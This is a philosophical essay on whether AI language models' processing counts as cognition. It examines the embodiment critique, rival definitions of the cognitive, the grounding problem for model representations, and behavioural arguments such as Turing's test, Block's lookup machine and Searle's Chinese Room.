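# Does AI processing count as cognition? What critics who call AI disembodied must accept

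## What the embodiment critique says and what it takes for granted

The embodiment critique of artificial intelligence holds that AI systems have no body, or not the right kind of body, and that this matters to what goes on inside them. It draws on a family of theories in philosophy and cognitive science which hold that human thinking depends on the body much more than the picture of the brain as a computer suggests. Critics draw conclusions of very different strength from these theories. Some say AI cognition is unlike human cognition because AI has no body (the difference claim). Others say AI cognition lacks particular abilities for that reason (the shortfall claim). The boldest say AI processing is not cognition at all, because cognition requires a body (the denial claim).

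Cognition usually means the processes behind perceiving, remembering, reasoning, planning and using language, though its exact boundary is disputed. Consciousness, or felt experience, is a separate question. A system might reason without feeling anything, so deciding whether it is conscious does not settle whether it thinks. Many writers also raise AI's lack of a body when they discuss consciousness. Nature's *Can AI ever be conscious?* (2026), a notice of a new book, presents the body as the neglected part of consciousness.

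Most of the recent argument concerns large language models (LLMs). An LLM is a neural network, a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers called parameters, that developers train to predict text. Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, the network computes a probability for each token that might come next. Training adjusts the parameters slightly to make the token that actually came next more probable, and repeats this across an enormous body of writing. To generate text, the software picks a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the sequence and starts again. After this initial training, developers usually train the model further, on human ratings of its answers or on problems whose solutions a program can check, so that it answers questions instead of just continuing a document.

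An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, a memory and an environment in which it can act over many steps. The model produces a command, such as one to search a website or run code. Ordinary software carries out the command and adds the result to the model's input, which the model uses to produce the next command. The same loop can drive a robot, but most agents act only on files, programs and web pages.

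The theories behind the critique go by the name of 4E cognition, after four adjectives:

- *Embodied* cognition depends on the body of the thinker. Whether a step looks climbable, for example, depends on the length of one's legs.
- *Embedded* cognition leans on its surroundings, as when a cook lays out the ingredients in the order of use and so has less to remember.
- *Extended* cognition has parts outside the head. On this view a notebook can belong to its owner's memory instead of merely helping it.
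- *Enactive* cognition is the activity by which a living being deals with what matters to it.

A system can fit some of these four strands and not others. An agent that keeps its task list in a file and consults it later looks extended, much as a person with a notebook does. Noller (2025), in *4E cognition and the coevolution of human–AI interaction*, applies all four to people and AI systems working together, where at least the person has a body. The critique of AI considered alone rests mainly on the embodied and enactive strands.

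### Difference, shortfall and denial

The difference claim is the easiest to accept. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (2025) says that chatbots lack every aspect of embodiment and learn from language alone, so it is "unsurprising that any intelligence they develop would be different from ours". The paper also argues that a good general notion of intelligence should allow for agents with other bodies or none. On this view, the lack of a body is a reason to expect a different kind of mind rather than no mind. A critic still has to support the claim that LLMs differ from people because they lack bodies. LLMs differ from people in several respects at once, including the very large amount of text they need to learn a language, so the critic has to show that the missing body explains a given difference better than the training does.

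A shortfall claim says that the systems cannot do a particular thing, which makes it easier to test. An early example is The Conversation's *It takes a body to understand the world*, about OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3. The article argued that people who understand the phrase "paper sandwich wrapper" know how the wrapper feels, what it weighs, and that it could serve as a ball or a hair covering, whereas GPT-3 only predicted words and did not have to use its predictions to get anything done. The point about getting things done is dated, since AI agents are built to carry out tasks, but the point about feel and weight still applies. *Bridging Brains and Machines* (2025), a survey of neuroscience and AI, makes a broader claim. It lists lack of embodiment as a key gap among the "cognitive limitations" of LLMs, attributes plausible but false answers to the resulting lack of contact with the world,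 and adds that a model's causal reasoning remains superficial without physical experience.

Each of these claims contains two assertions, that an ability is missing and that the lack of a body is the cause, and either can be false without the other. People have bodies and still say false things with confidence, so confident error alone is poor evidence of disembodiment. AI's abilities also keep changing. *Unconscious by default?* (Fleming, December 2026), an essay by a cognitive scientist, points to the "staggering advances in mathematics" that AI had made in the preceding weeks. Mathematics is not causal reasoning about the physical world, so a narrow version of the survey's complaint may survive, but a general claim that systems without bodies reason only superficially does not.

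Under the denial claim, better performance makes no difference. In *The Embodied Hijack*, Macrine (2026) asks why people keep treating chatbots as agents even when they believe chatbots have no mind, and proposes an evolutionary answer. Throughout human history, only living creatures that could be harmed and had to keep themselves going communicated fluently and responsively, so human brains take fluency as a sign of such a creature. On this account, language models are fluent without being such creatures, and people misattribute agency and understanding to them. The hypothesis predicts that people's reactions should follow the signals a system gives off, whatever they believe about the system, and researchers could test this. If the prediction turned out to be true, it would explain why people see minds in chatbots, but the explanation would hold whether or not chatbots have minds. Macrine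 assumes from the start that the attribution is an error.

*Large Models of What?* (2024) makes a similar argument about language. It holds that human language is something vulnerable, living people do with one another, and that LLM engineers build tools that imitate it. It compares them to aeronautical engineers, who do not aim to explain how animals fly and so use different methods from zoologists. This is a fair point about the aims of two professions, but it is awkward support for denial, because aeroplanes do fly. If language models stand to human language as aircraft stand to birds, the natural conclusion is that they do the same thing by other means, which is the difference claim again.

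### One title, several readings

Anthony Chemero, a philosopher and cognitive scientist at the University of Cincinnati, states the critique in the title of a two-page article in *Nature Human Behaviour*, *LLMs differ from human cognition because they are not embodied* (2023). The title compares a kind of system with a kind of process, which leaves it open to two readings. It could mean that LLMs have a cognition of their own that is unlike the human one, just as "Goat's milk differs from cow's milk" compares two sorts of milk. It could also mean that humans have cognition and LLMs have something else, just as "A decoy differs from a living duck" compares a duck with something that is not a duck.

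The article's abstract suggests another reading, that the argument is about scientific method. It calls LLMs impressive but says they "cannot replace all scientific theories of cognition", and that a science of cognition must focus on humans as embodied, social animals in their material, cultural and technological settings. On this reading, Chemero is arguing against researchers who hope to learn how people think by studying language models. One can agree with him without taking a view on whether the models think. Taken literally, though, a science of cognition that must focus on humans would exclude octopuses and crows as well as LLMs, so readers probably should not rely too heavily on the abstract's wording.

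In the University of Cincinnati's *AI not intelligent like its maker* (2023), a news item about the article, Chemero says that AI is "definitely intelligent" in the everyday sense of the word and that there have been intelligent computers for years. This fits the difference claim. But he also says that LLMs do not know what the things they say mean, which is a shortfall. He explains both by saying that LLMs "don't give a damn". On his account, things matter to human beings because they are committed to their own survival, and nothing matters to an LLM. His remarks leave open whether caring is part of all cognition or only of human cognition. If only human cognition requires it, an indifferent system could still think in its own way. If all cognition does, such a system does not think, and calling it intelligent is only a manner of speaking.

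*Intertwined Creatures* (Chemero, 2026) develops the positive side of the view. Its publisher, Columbia University Press, says the book opposes the common idea that the mind is internal, isolated and unknowable from outside. The book draws on experimental work and philosophy to argue that the mind is intertwined with the world and depends on the body, the surrounding environment and other people. The publisher calls the case for a social self urgent "especially in the age of AI". In an endorsement, the scientist Scott Kelso goes further and recommends the book as a rebuttal of the idea that the brain is a computer and thinking is computation.

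If Kelso's description is right, it brings Chemero closer to denying that LLMs think. If thinking is not computation, then an LLM does not think merely by carrying out the right computations. It still would not follow that an LLM cannot think. Tomatoes in a field depend on soil, but growers can also raise them without it. Similarly, a critic who has evidence that human minds depend on bodies and other people needs a further argument to show that every possible mind does.

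### Three statements that cannot all be true

The need for that further argument shows up when the assumptions stand side by side:

1. Some AI systems resemble human thinkers closely enough, in behaviour or function, for their processing to be cognition.
2. Cognition requires a body of a specified kind.
3. Those AI systems have no such body.

These three claims cannot all be true: cognition requires a certain kind of body, AI systems lack that kind of body, and AI systems have cognition. Anyone who accepts the first two must deny that the systems have cognition, whatever they resemble. If the systems do have cognition, then either cognition does not require such a body or the systems have one.

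Critics who make the denial claim accept the body requirement and that AI fails it, and conclude that the resemblance is not enough. The difference and shortfall claims, which say that AI cognition is different or limited, imply that AI has some cognition, though their supporters do not always seem to see this. Since these critics also hold that AI has no body, they have given up the body requirement. They cannot then argue that cognition needs a body when someone points out that the systems perform fairly well.

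Critics can easily concede by accident that AI processing is cognition. In a personal essay from December 2025, a writer went through the four E's one at a time, judged that AI agents are not embodied, and concluded that AI cognition is obviously different from human cognition. The writer noted in a footnote that this wording grants that AI cognition is cognition, which they were not entirely ready to do. That hesitation is reasonable, and a critic can always say instead that what happens in an LLM differs from cognition. But this version denies that AI processing is cognition, and that denial needs a defence that the original claim did not.

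That defence has to use "body" in one sense throughout. It is fairly easy to argue that a thinker needs some sort of contact with the world, and very easy to show that an LLM has no metabolism. But these points don't together show that an LLM can't think, because contact with the world and metabolism are different things. The Splintered Mind's *The Appeal of (Semi-?) Biological Naturalism about Consciousness* (2026) finds the same demand in arguments that AI cannot be conscious. Such an argument must name a biological property that standard AI systems cannot have and show that consciousness is impossible without it. The blog's example is the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's suggestion that the property might be metabolism. This suggestion works only if drawing power from a solar panel doesn't count as metabolism, and it comes with little positive argument that consciousness requires metabolism.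 An argument that AI lacks cognition must meet the same two requirements, with cognition in place of consciousness.

Anyone who holds both that AI processing is cognition and that cognition requires a certain kind of body must deny that AI lacks such a body. They could point out that computers are physical objects, that some models control robots, and that some writers describe LLMs as embodied in a world of text. But this reply means giving up the critique, which faults AI for lacking the required body. It also risks defining "body" so loosely that a thermostat has one.

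Rejecting the body requirement means accepting that cognition is possible without a body. Ma and Narayanan (2026) take this position on intelligence in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*. They define an intelligent agent as one that has motives, can predict what will happen, understands cause and effect, and learns from experience. They argue that an agent without a body could meet all four conditions if it has grounding, the connection by which words or inner states come to be about things in the world. A theorist who thinks that only living things can be motivated will deny that a disembodied agent meets even the first condition. Rejecting the body requirement also narrows theories of embodiment to accounts of how humans and other animals think, rather than of what thinking is. A critic who only wanted to say that AI is different loses little by accepting this.

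The remaining choice is to deny that the resemblance is close enough, which means denying cognition to systems that do intellectual work. Fleming argues that models with billions of parameters have developed capacities that people firmly associated with the human mind only a few years ago, and that understanding them will take a recognisably psychological science. A critic who disagrees has to explain what such a system is doing, if not reasoning, when it produces a correct proof of a theorem that nobody had proved before. *Sense-Making Reconsidered* directs this challenge at embodied and enactive theorists in particular, who long held that linguistic competence of this kind was impossible without sense-making, the activity of a living being for which things are good or bad. LLMs now have that competence, so either a system can make sense of things without a living body, or using language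 this well never required sense-making. The second answer preserves the link between sense-making and life, but it means that fluent language is no longer evidence of the kind of mind these theorists care about.

Critics can reject the claim that AI processing is cognition in two ways. They can argue that it resembles human thinking less than it seems to, but then they must check again with every new model. Or they can grant any degree of resemblance and argue that resemblance doesn't determine whether something is cognition. New models don't threaten this second argument, but critics who make it need to identify a condition that human thinkers meet and these systems fail, and give some reason to think that it distinguishes cognition and not just life.

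## What would make a process cognitive

Remembering a name is clearly a cognitive process and sneezing clearly isn't, but people disagree about whether a language model's processing is cognitive. Someone who says that AI has cognition and someone who says that it has none may both be reporting their intuitions. To do better, they need a condition, or a set of conditions, that separates cognitive processes from all others. Philosophers call this the mark of the cognitive. According to Elpidorou's *Reasoning about the Mark of the Cognitive*, they hope it will explain what makes a process cognitive and therefore where cognition begins and ends.

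Much of the search for a definition grew out of the extended view of cognition, also called the extended mind. In 1998, the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers illustrated this view with Otto, an imaginary man with Alzheimer's disease who uses a notebook to look up the address of the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Opponents answered that the notebook is only a tool. Neither side could win without saying what it meant by a cognitive process, so the dispute produced several of the definitions below.

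### The main proposals

The best-known definition comes from Adams and Aizawa (2001), who oppose Clark and Chalmers. In *The bounds of cognition*, they hold that cognition consists of certain sorts of causal process that involve non-derived content. Content is what a state means or is about. The numeral 7 has derived content, since it stands for seven only because people have agreed that it does. A thought about seven has non-derived content, since it needs no such agreement. Their later book of the same title makes non-derived content an essential condition of cognition.

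For a process to be cognitive, the mechanisms that work on this content must also be of a cognitive kind, and Adams and Aizawa expect psychology to identify them. In *Defending the Bounds of Cognition* they support the idea with examples from chemistry and physics, and with psychological laws. One is Weber's law, by which the smallest difference a person can notice between two weights grows in proportion to the weights. Other laws govern how people form and recall memories, none of which apply to a notebook. Adams and Aizawa admit that psychology has no well-established theory of what constitutes the cognitive, so half of their definition remains to be filled in. They also allow that cognition outside the skull is possible, and deny only that anyone has shown it exists.

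Mark Rowlands, who defends the extended mind, thought that all the objections to it came down to the lack of a mark, and he supplied one with four parts. A process is cognitive if it meets all of these conditions:

1. It manipulates and transforms structures that carry information.
2. Its proper function, meaning the job it is there to do, is to make information available that was not available before, either to the subject or to later processing.
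3. It does this by producing in the subject a state that represents something, with content that is not derived.
4. It belongs to that subject.

Rowlands took these conditions from the way cognitive scientists explain abilities such as vision. The brain processes patterns of light on the retina to work out shapes and distances that the unprocessed patterns did not make available. The fourth condition keeps tools from qualifying as cognitive on their own. A telescope transforms light usefully, but the astronomer does the seeing. Rowlands offers his conditions as sufficient, not necessary, so critics can't use them to rule out a process that fails one of them, since it might still be cognitive for some other reason.

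Rupert (2013), another critic of the extended mind, takes cognition to be whatever produces intelligent behaviour, and leaves it to science to discover what that is. In *Memory, Natural Kinds, and Cognitive Extension*, he observes that nearly all detailed models in cognitive science separate a persisting architecture, the mechanisms a person brings to one task after another, from everything else that contributes to behaviour on a given occasion. He identifies cognitive processes with the workings of that integrated architecture. Otto's notebook contributes to what Otto does, but it is outside the architecture. Rupert trusts these models because they account for more of the data than broad explanations in terms of what Otto believes and wants. Nothing in his account restricts the architecture to living tissue. One of his examples is a system that locates a sound by using the distance between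 its two receivers, which could be a person's ears or a robot's sensors.

Cameron Buckner's cluster account treats cognition as a group of properties that tend to occur together, rather than defining it by a single condition. These properties include learning quickly, adjusting to context, grasping abstract relations and holding back a habitual response. A creature can lack some of them and still qualify, much as a three-legged dog is still a dog. Buckner takes this approach from comparative psychologists, who look at several signs at once when deciding whether an animal solved a problem by cognition or by simple association.

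Colin Allen doubts that anybody needs a definition of cognition. Biologists work without an agreed definition of life, and he sees no reason for cognitive scientists to be more embarrassed than biologists are. Different research traditions use the word "cognition" for different purposes, and he thinks they should continue to do so. This is sensible advice for researchers, but it is less useful to someone who asserts that AI has no cognition, because that person has already drawn a boundary. If Allen is right, the critic should drop the general word and say which abilities or mechanisms AI lacks.

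Hayles, a literary scholar, makes the most liberal proposal here. In *Cognitive Modes and Their Relation to Large Language Models (LLMs)*, she defines cognition as "a process that interprets information within contexts that connect it with meaning". She gives it five criteria: sensing, interpreting, responding flexibly, anticipating and learning. She wants to separate cognition from fixed, automatic adaptation, and says that no set of criteria is right, only more or less useful. In one of her examples, biologists had taken hatching in Costa Rican tree frogs to be automatic until Karen Warkentin found that embryos hatch early when a snake attacks the eggs, and even burst out of eggs already in the snake's mouth. Hayles counts bacteria and plants as cognitive, and says that LLMs have cognitive capabilities too, although she wrote her five criteria for living organisms.

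### Five test cases

The simplest thermostats contain a metal strip that bends as the room cools and closes a switch. A pocket calculator turns key presses into digits on a display. A bacterium such as *E. coli* finds sugar by comparing the concentration now with the concentration a moment ago and changing direction less often while the level is rising. Otto's notebook holds the museum's address. To find out why a program crashes, a language model agent reads the files, runs a test, gets an error message, and revises its guess.

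These definitions were written mostly with people, animals and notebooks in mind, so many entries below apply their conditions to cases the original texts do not discuss.

| Proposal | Thermostat | Calculator | Bacterium | Notebook | Language model agent | Mentions a body? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adams and Aizawa | No | No, its symbols are conventional | Probably not, wrong mechanisms | No, its symbols are conventional | Open: depends on content and mechanisms | No |
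| Rowlands | Not shown, no subject | Only as part of a user's thinking | Depends on whether it is a subject | Only as part of Otto's remembering | Depends on whether there is a subject | No, but requires a subject |
| Rupert | No, nothing intelligent to explain | No | Doubtful | No, outside the architecture | Plausibly yes for the network, less so for its files | No |
| Buckner | No | No | Few of the properties | No | Many of the properties | No |
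| Allen | No general answer | No general answer | No general answer | No general answer | No general answer | No |
| Hayles | No, automatic feedback | No, fixed responses | Yes | No | Yes for the model | Only through sensing |

None of the six definitions counts the thermostat, the calculator, or the notebook on its own as cognitive. This matters because people who resist calling AI cognitive often fear that they would then have to call thermostats cognitive too. Even Hayles's definition, the most liberal of the six, excludes devices that work by automatic feedback.

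The bacterium and the agent are harder cases. The bacterium has a body, feeds itself and can die, and none of this is true of the agent. If having a body mattered most, the bacterium would have the better claim to cognition. But the agent has the better claim on Buckner's account, and probably on Rupert's too, since the same network works on one task after another and produces behaviour that seems to need explaining in terms of intelligence.

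None of the six definitions requires a body, though some others involve one. The philosopher Joe Gough mentions that Sims and Kiverstein prefer allostasis as the mark of cognition, meaning an organism's regulation of its own body by preparing for needs before they arise. Other theorists make life itself the criterion. A critic who accepts one of the six can still bring in the body indirectly, by arguing that only a living body can be a subject, or that only something with senses can have states with content. Most of the debate about language models has been about content.

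### Why so much rests on content

In *Extensive enactivism*, Hutto, Kirchhoff and Myin (2014) give a reason why content keeps turning up in these definitions. They criticize functionalism, the view that a mental state is the state it is because of its causal role. The parts of a stomach also have causal roles, so functionalists have to say which roles are cognitive. They usually answer that the cognitive roles are those of states that represent something. Hutto, Kirchhoff and Myin argue that a pure functionalism, which drops content without replacing it, has no mark of the cognitive. Functionalists can reply that they use psychology or everyday talk about the mind to pick the roles, but then they are relying on more than the causal roles themselves.

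The three take a radical enactive view, on which basic minds have no content. A critic of AI who shares this view can't argue that a language model has no cognition because its states lack content, since on this view a cat can stalk a mouse without content too. The critic has to base the argument on the activity of living beings instead.

Oved, Krishnaswamy and colleagues (2024) do use content to deny that LLMs think. In *Computational Thought Experiments for a More Rigorous Philosophy and Science*, they say that LLM processing is not cognitive because it is not representational. They require an agent to have sensory and motor representations, treat them as having come from outside, and try to explain them with a model of an external world. On their account, actual contact with the world is neither necessary nor sufficient, so a brain in a vat could think if it took its experiences to be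 experiences of something. They say LLMs fail these requirements because LLMs do not treat text as somebody's utterance or images as having an outside cause.

This denial of cognition doesn't depend on whether a system is biological. Oved and colleagues build simulated toddlers in virtual worlds, and leave open whether such creatures would have real minds. Their verdict on LLMs also depends on the claim that these systems treat nothing as coming from outside themselves, which is less obvious for agents. An agent that reads an error message and concludes that a file is missing appears to treat the message as the effect of something outside itself. This doesn't show that the agent has the sensory and motor representations they require, but it makes their claim harder to defend without qualification.

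### Does a model's inner state mean anything by itself?

The argument that AI processing does not count as cognition goes back to a problem that the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad posed in 1990. Someone who tries to learn Chinese from a Chinese dictionary alone will look up one unknown symbol and find only more unknown symbols. Unless some of the symbols connect with things in the world, the search never ends. Older programs handled symbols, while a language model handles vectors, which are long lists of numbers. But if the model learns only from text, it seems to have the same problem.

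Emily Bender and Alexander Koller illustrated the worry with a story in 2020. Two castaways on separate islands exchange messages by telegraph through an underwater cable. An octopus that knows no English taps the cable, learns which signals tend to follow which, and one day cuts the cable and starts answering both of them. Its replies may make sense to the castaways. But the octopus has never encountered a coconut, and nothing connects its signal for "coconut" with coconuts, so the castaways seem to supply all the meaning.

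*The Vector Grounding Problem*, by Coelho Mollo and Millière, defends the opposite view, but first makes the octopus harder to detect. Bender and Koller expected it to give itself away when a castaway asked how to build a coconut catapult. The 2023 preprint points out that LLMs often answer such questions plausibly, so its version assumes that the castaways might never notice the switch. The argument then no longer depends on the octopus making mistakes.

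Their reply, whose final version appeared in 2026, uses a theory of how any state, in a brain or elsewhere, comes to be about something. First, the state must carry information about the thing, as smoke carries information about fire because fire causes it. This isn't enough, because a representation can be mistaken and smoke can't. The state must therefore also have a history of selection, meaning that it exists, or has persisted, because carrying that information was useful. For example, evolution kept certain cells in the visual part of the brain because they respond to edges. Responding to edges is therefore their function, and when one of them fires without an edge, it misrepresents. Philosophers call theories of this type teleosemantic.

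Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that language models can meet both conditions. Their training text comes from people who live among the things they write about, so it carries second-hand information about those things. People depend on second-hand information too. Most have never been near enriched uranium, but they can still think about it. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that the selection condition can be met through further training, in which people rate a model's answers. Raters are told to prefer true answers, and whether an answer about the world is true depends on how the world is. Training therefore keeps the inner states that help produce true answers, and keeps them because of the information they carry. Giving true answers is thus one of the model's functions, and it fails at that function when it gives a false one.

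The rating stage matters because it selects answers by their meaning rather than by how probable their words are. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) draws this contrast. If most people who write about a subject make the same mistake, prediction alone will teach the model to repeat it. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest, more tentatively, that prediction could be enough in a closed domain such as a board game.

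*The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) gives the example of a network that learned only from lists of moves in the game Othello. Researchers read the position on the board from the network's inner states. When they altered the state for one square, the network chose moves that would be legal on the altered board. Later work found that the network seems to use many local and sometimes conflicting rules rather than one coherent procedure, but it still tracked the board without having been given one.

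Experiments of this kind can test part of the theory on language models. Suppose a model has to choose between "is" and "are" after "The keys to the cabinet". Researchers can train a small program, called a probe, to read from the model's inner state whether the subject is singular or plural. Then they can erase that information and see whether the model's verbs stop agreeing with their subjects. If the model makes a mistake, they can check whether the probe reads the wrong number from the state, correct the state, and see whether the model then chooses the right verb. As Millière and Buckner point out, a successful test would still not prove that the state represents anything. That also requires a theory of what the state is supposed to track, and here the theory appeals to the history of selection.

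If content depends on information and selection, as the theory holds, a body is neither necessary nor sufficient for it. Mounting a language model on a robot, so that it turns spoken requests into commands for a separate controller, gives its states no new meaning. Training the whole system on the results of its own movements might, and Coelho Mollo and Millière mention recent robot models for which developers combine images, language and recorded actions. Sensory data are not enough either. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine an implant that records everything its wearers see, hear and do over a lifetime, and a network that learns to predict the recordings. They admit that such recordings would contain far more information about the world than text does. The network would link "football" with kicks and cheering crowds, but it would still have only data that other people had gathered.

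Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, objects that the theory's support comes from animal cases and doesn't carry over to language models. A frog whose fly detector misfires goes hungry, so contact with real flies shaped the detector. A language model's answers only have to satisfy a human rater, and only the rater has contact with the world. Cojocariu adds that a child gets to know cats by meeting them and then learns a word for something already familiar, while the model learns the word without meeting any cats.

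The objection identifies a difference, but it isn't clear that this difference deprives the model's states of content. Coelho Mollo and Millière can say that dependence on people explains how those states came to mean something, which is compatible with their having that meaning. A chemistry student's ideas about uranium also depend a good deal on what a teacher marked as correct. And some training doesn't rely on a rater's opinion. When a program checks whether a model's code runs, the result depends on what the code does. Such checks help to answer the objection for code and mathematics, but less so for subjects like cats.

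Another problem is that the raters reward what they believe, and perhaps what pleases them, so a model's states might have the function of tracking approval instead of truth. The theory offers no quick way to tell which. It also offers no quick way to tell whether a frog's detector is for flies or for small dark moving things, yet few people conclude that the detector represents nothing.

Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, take a position between the two sides. On their view, LLMs avoid the grounding problem without solving it, because the models work with content that people have already connected with the world. A model's sentences would then have derived content, as a library's books do, and would not meet Adams and Aizawa's condition. But that condition concerns inner states, and no convention fixes what a pattern of activity inside a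 network stands for. Researchers have to find out by experiment what it tracks, as they do with neurons. Such a pattern may have no content, but any content it does have isn't derived in the way that a numeral's meaning is. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) rejects the distinction between original and derived meaning for brains as well as machines.

Adams and Aizawa are not in a strong position to settle this. Menary objects in *The holy grail of cognitivism* (2010) that they have no naturalistic theory of what gives a state its content, which he calls "a glaring hole". This omission matters more for AI than it did for notebooks, which fail their content condition on almost any theory of content. If they adopted the teleosemantic theory, some language models could meet the condition. They could instead choose a theory on which content requires senses, but they would need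 to defend that requirement before using it against AI.

Even a model whose states have content might not think. Wojciech Kryszak, commenting on Coelho Mollo and Millière's summary of their paper, asks how an LLM differs from an industrial controller that engineers tune until it behaves well. As far as content goes, the two may differ only in degree. Coelho Mollo and Millière say that having states with content does not entail having a mind or understanding language, which leads *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) to ask what such grounding is good for. In this debate, it only removes one reason for saying that a model can't have cognition, and leaves open whether the model's mechanisms are of the right kind.

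### The danger of defining AI in or out

Any definition of cognition has to start from cases that people already agree about, and most of those are human. One could object that this settles the AI case in advance. If a theorist defines cognition by features of human thinking and then finds that a machine lacks them, this shows only that the machine differs from humans. For example, human weight perception follows Weber's law. A system that could tell any two weights apart perfectly would break the law, but it would be odd to conclude from its precision that it does not perceive weight.

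Adams and Aizawa accept that a definition drawn only from normal human cognition would be too parochial, and they treat human cases as a first step. Their comparison with chemistry suggests how the next step might go. People first learned to recognise gold from the samples they had, and chemists later found out what those samples had in common. They could then reject a yellow metal that had passed for gold and accept gold from a place nobody had visited before. Starting with local samples did no harm because the samples shared a structure that chemists could discover.

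Cognition may have no such structure. Rupert raises this doubt about memory in an argument against the extended mind. A description of human memory that includes its particular patterns of forgetting and interference doesn't fit notebooks, and one loose enough to fit notebooks explains very little. The same choice arises for AI, where a useful definition would have to fall between those extremes and may not exist.

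A definition can also be biased in favour of machines. Cognitive science developed alongside the computer and borrowed much of its vocabulary from computing, so a definition in terms of information processing will tend to include computers. Hayles's test of usefulness doesn't remove the problem, because people want the word for different purposes.

The fairest procedure is probably to defend a condition for cognition without mentioning AI, by showing that it explains why remembering and reasoning belong in the same category and digestion does not, and only then to apply it to a machine. Buckner comes closest to this, since he works from research on many species. But animal research can't show whether thinking depends on having a body, because every animal that psychologists have tested had one.

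## Whether behaving like a thinker is enough

Nobody can observe another person's thinking directly. People watch what others do, listen to what they say, and conclude that others think. The simplest argument that AI systems have cognition applies the same reasoning to machines:

1. Some kinds of behaviour, such as answering unexpected questions sensibly and solving new problems, are good evidence of cognition.
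2. Some AI systems behave in these ways.
3. No other fact about these systems outweighs the evidence.
4. It is therefore reasonable to believe that these systems have cognition.

A stronger version of this argument treats behaviour as the definition of cognition instead of as evidence for it. Anything able to behave like a thinker would then be a thinker, and the third premise would be unnecessary because nothing could outweigh the behaviour. The best-known thought experiments about thinking machines are objections to this definition, and they are much weaker as objections to the argument from evidence.

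### Turing's game and Block's machine

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with one that people could test. In his imitation game, a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries to work out which is which. Turing chose typing to hide their bodies from the judge, because he wanted to separate intellectual abilities from physical ones. Someone who believes that thinking depends on the body will doubt that the two can be separated so cleanly.

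Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* that Turing did not claim that being indistinguishable from a human logically guarantees thought. Stevan Harnad, who posed the grounding problem, took Turing's imitation game to be about fairness. In his view, if you had written to a pen-pal all your life, you would conclude that they had a mind without ever meeting them, and it would be arbitrary not to conclude the same about a machine just because it was a machine. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) adopt this reading in *Deflating Deflationism* and conclude that people should attribute a mind to such a correspondent until they find a reason not to.

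In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block attacked the stronger idea that intelligence, in the sense of having thought or reason at all, consists in passing a test like Turing's. He first noted that human judges are unreliable. Joseph Weizenbaum's early chatbot ELIZA looked for key words such as "father" and returned a stock reply, yet Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it privately. Other judges might reject an intelligent machine because its style seemed mechanical. Block therefore offered his opponents a better definition that did not depend on a judge. It defined intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly to any sequence of remarks.

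Block then described a machine that meets the definition. A large team of programmers lists every possible hour-long typed conversation in which one party always replies sensibly. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds a conversation on the list that begins with that sentence and prints the next line. After the person's next remark, it finds a conversation that begins with all three lines and prints the fourth. The machine can reply sensibly to anything the person types during the hour, but Block says that it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of all its replies, including any clever puns.

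A rough calculation shows why nobody could build it. Suppose the person types thirty remarks in the hour and chooses each from only a thousand possibilities. Even if the programmers write just one reply to each remark, they have to cover 1,000^30 conversations, or 10^90. The observable universe contains about 10^80 atoms, so every atom would have to store ten billion conversations.

Block's argument requires only that the machine be possible in principle, since a definition should hold for imaginary cases too. If the machine isn't intelligent, then intelligence depends partly on how a system produces its behaviour. The system doesn't have to work the way humans do. Block says it would be chauvinism to call Martians unintelligent because their minds worked by different mechanisms. He says only that his machine lacks the "richness" of processing that intelligence requires, and admits he can't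 say much about what this richness is. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner process, shows that it lacks intelligence.

The example of a machine that stores all its replies is less useful against real systems, because such a machine would be impossibly large. A system that fits inside a data centre and can converse for an hour on any subject must work out most of its replies, since it has no room to store them.

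Block's paper offers a more useful test for AI, based on an example in which a man named Jones plays two chess grandmasters at once. He plays brilliantly against both by copying each one's moves against the other. His play is no evidence of his own intelligence, because it echoes theirs. A critic of AI can likewise ask whether a model's performance echoes the intelligence of the people who wrote its training text.

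### The Chinese Room

In 1980, John Searle used a thought experiment called the Chinese Room to argue that running the right program isn't enough for understanding. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. He follows rules for matching characters by their shape and passes back other characters, which the people outside read as a fluent speaker's answers. The man understands neither the questions nor the answers. Searle argued that a computer also only manipulates symbols by their shape, so it doesn't understand them either.

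The example shows that something can carry out every step of a program without understanding what the symbols mean, but it doesn't settle whether the man is the one who would have to understand. Many critics replied that the whole system of man, rulebook and notes understands Chinese, much as a person can understand it although no single neuron does. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook and do everything in his head, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. (Searle also didn't think that putting the computer in a robot would help.) His critics can reply that the man's head would then contain a second system that does understand. Which answer seems right depends largely on whether one already thinks that following rules could amount to understanding.

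### From answering questions to having a mind

Cappelen and Dever (2025) make the most ambitious recent argument from behaviour, and they do it without definitions. *Going Whole Hog* begins with plain descriptions of what ChatGPT does. In their description, if you ask it for the capital of France, it understands the question and tells you that the answer is Paris. If you ask for help with a weekend there, it suggests what to do and in what order. If you correct it about who wrote a book, it acknowledges the mistake.

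Cappelen and Dever then add that some abilities and mental states imply others. Anything that understands questions in English knows what English words mean. Anything that reliably answers questions on a topic knows things about the topic, and whatever it knows, it also believes. Answering is an action, actions involve intentions, and anything that intends to do something has the goal of doing it. Anything that can choose actions to reach its goals and choose answers to questions can reason. They conclude that LLMs are full linguistic and cognitive agents, with beliefs, desires, intentions and plans.

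A critic could accept that an AI answers questions but deny that it therefore knows anything. Cappelen and Dever imagine Adam, who agrees that Anthropic's model Claude has told him the capital of Spain but denies that Claude knows it. They ask how Adam finds out what anyone knows. Teachers set tests because correct answers are a sign of knowledge. If Adam rejects this sign only for Claude, he needs to give a reason, and if he rejects it for everyone, he can hardly discover what other people know.

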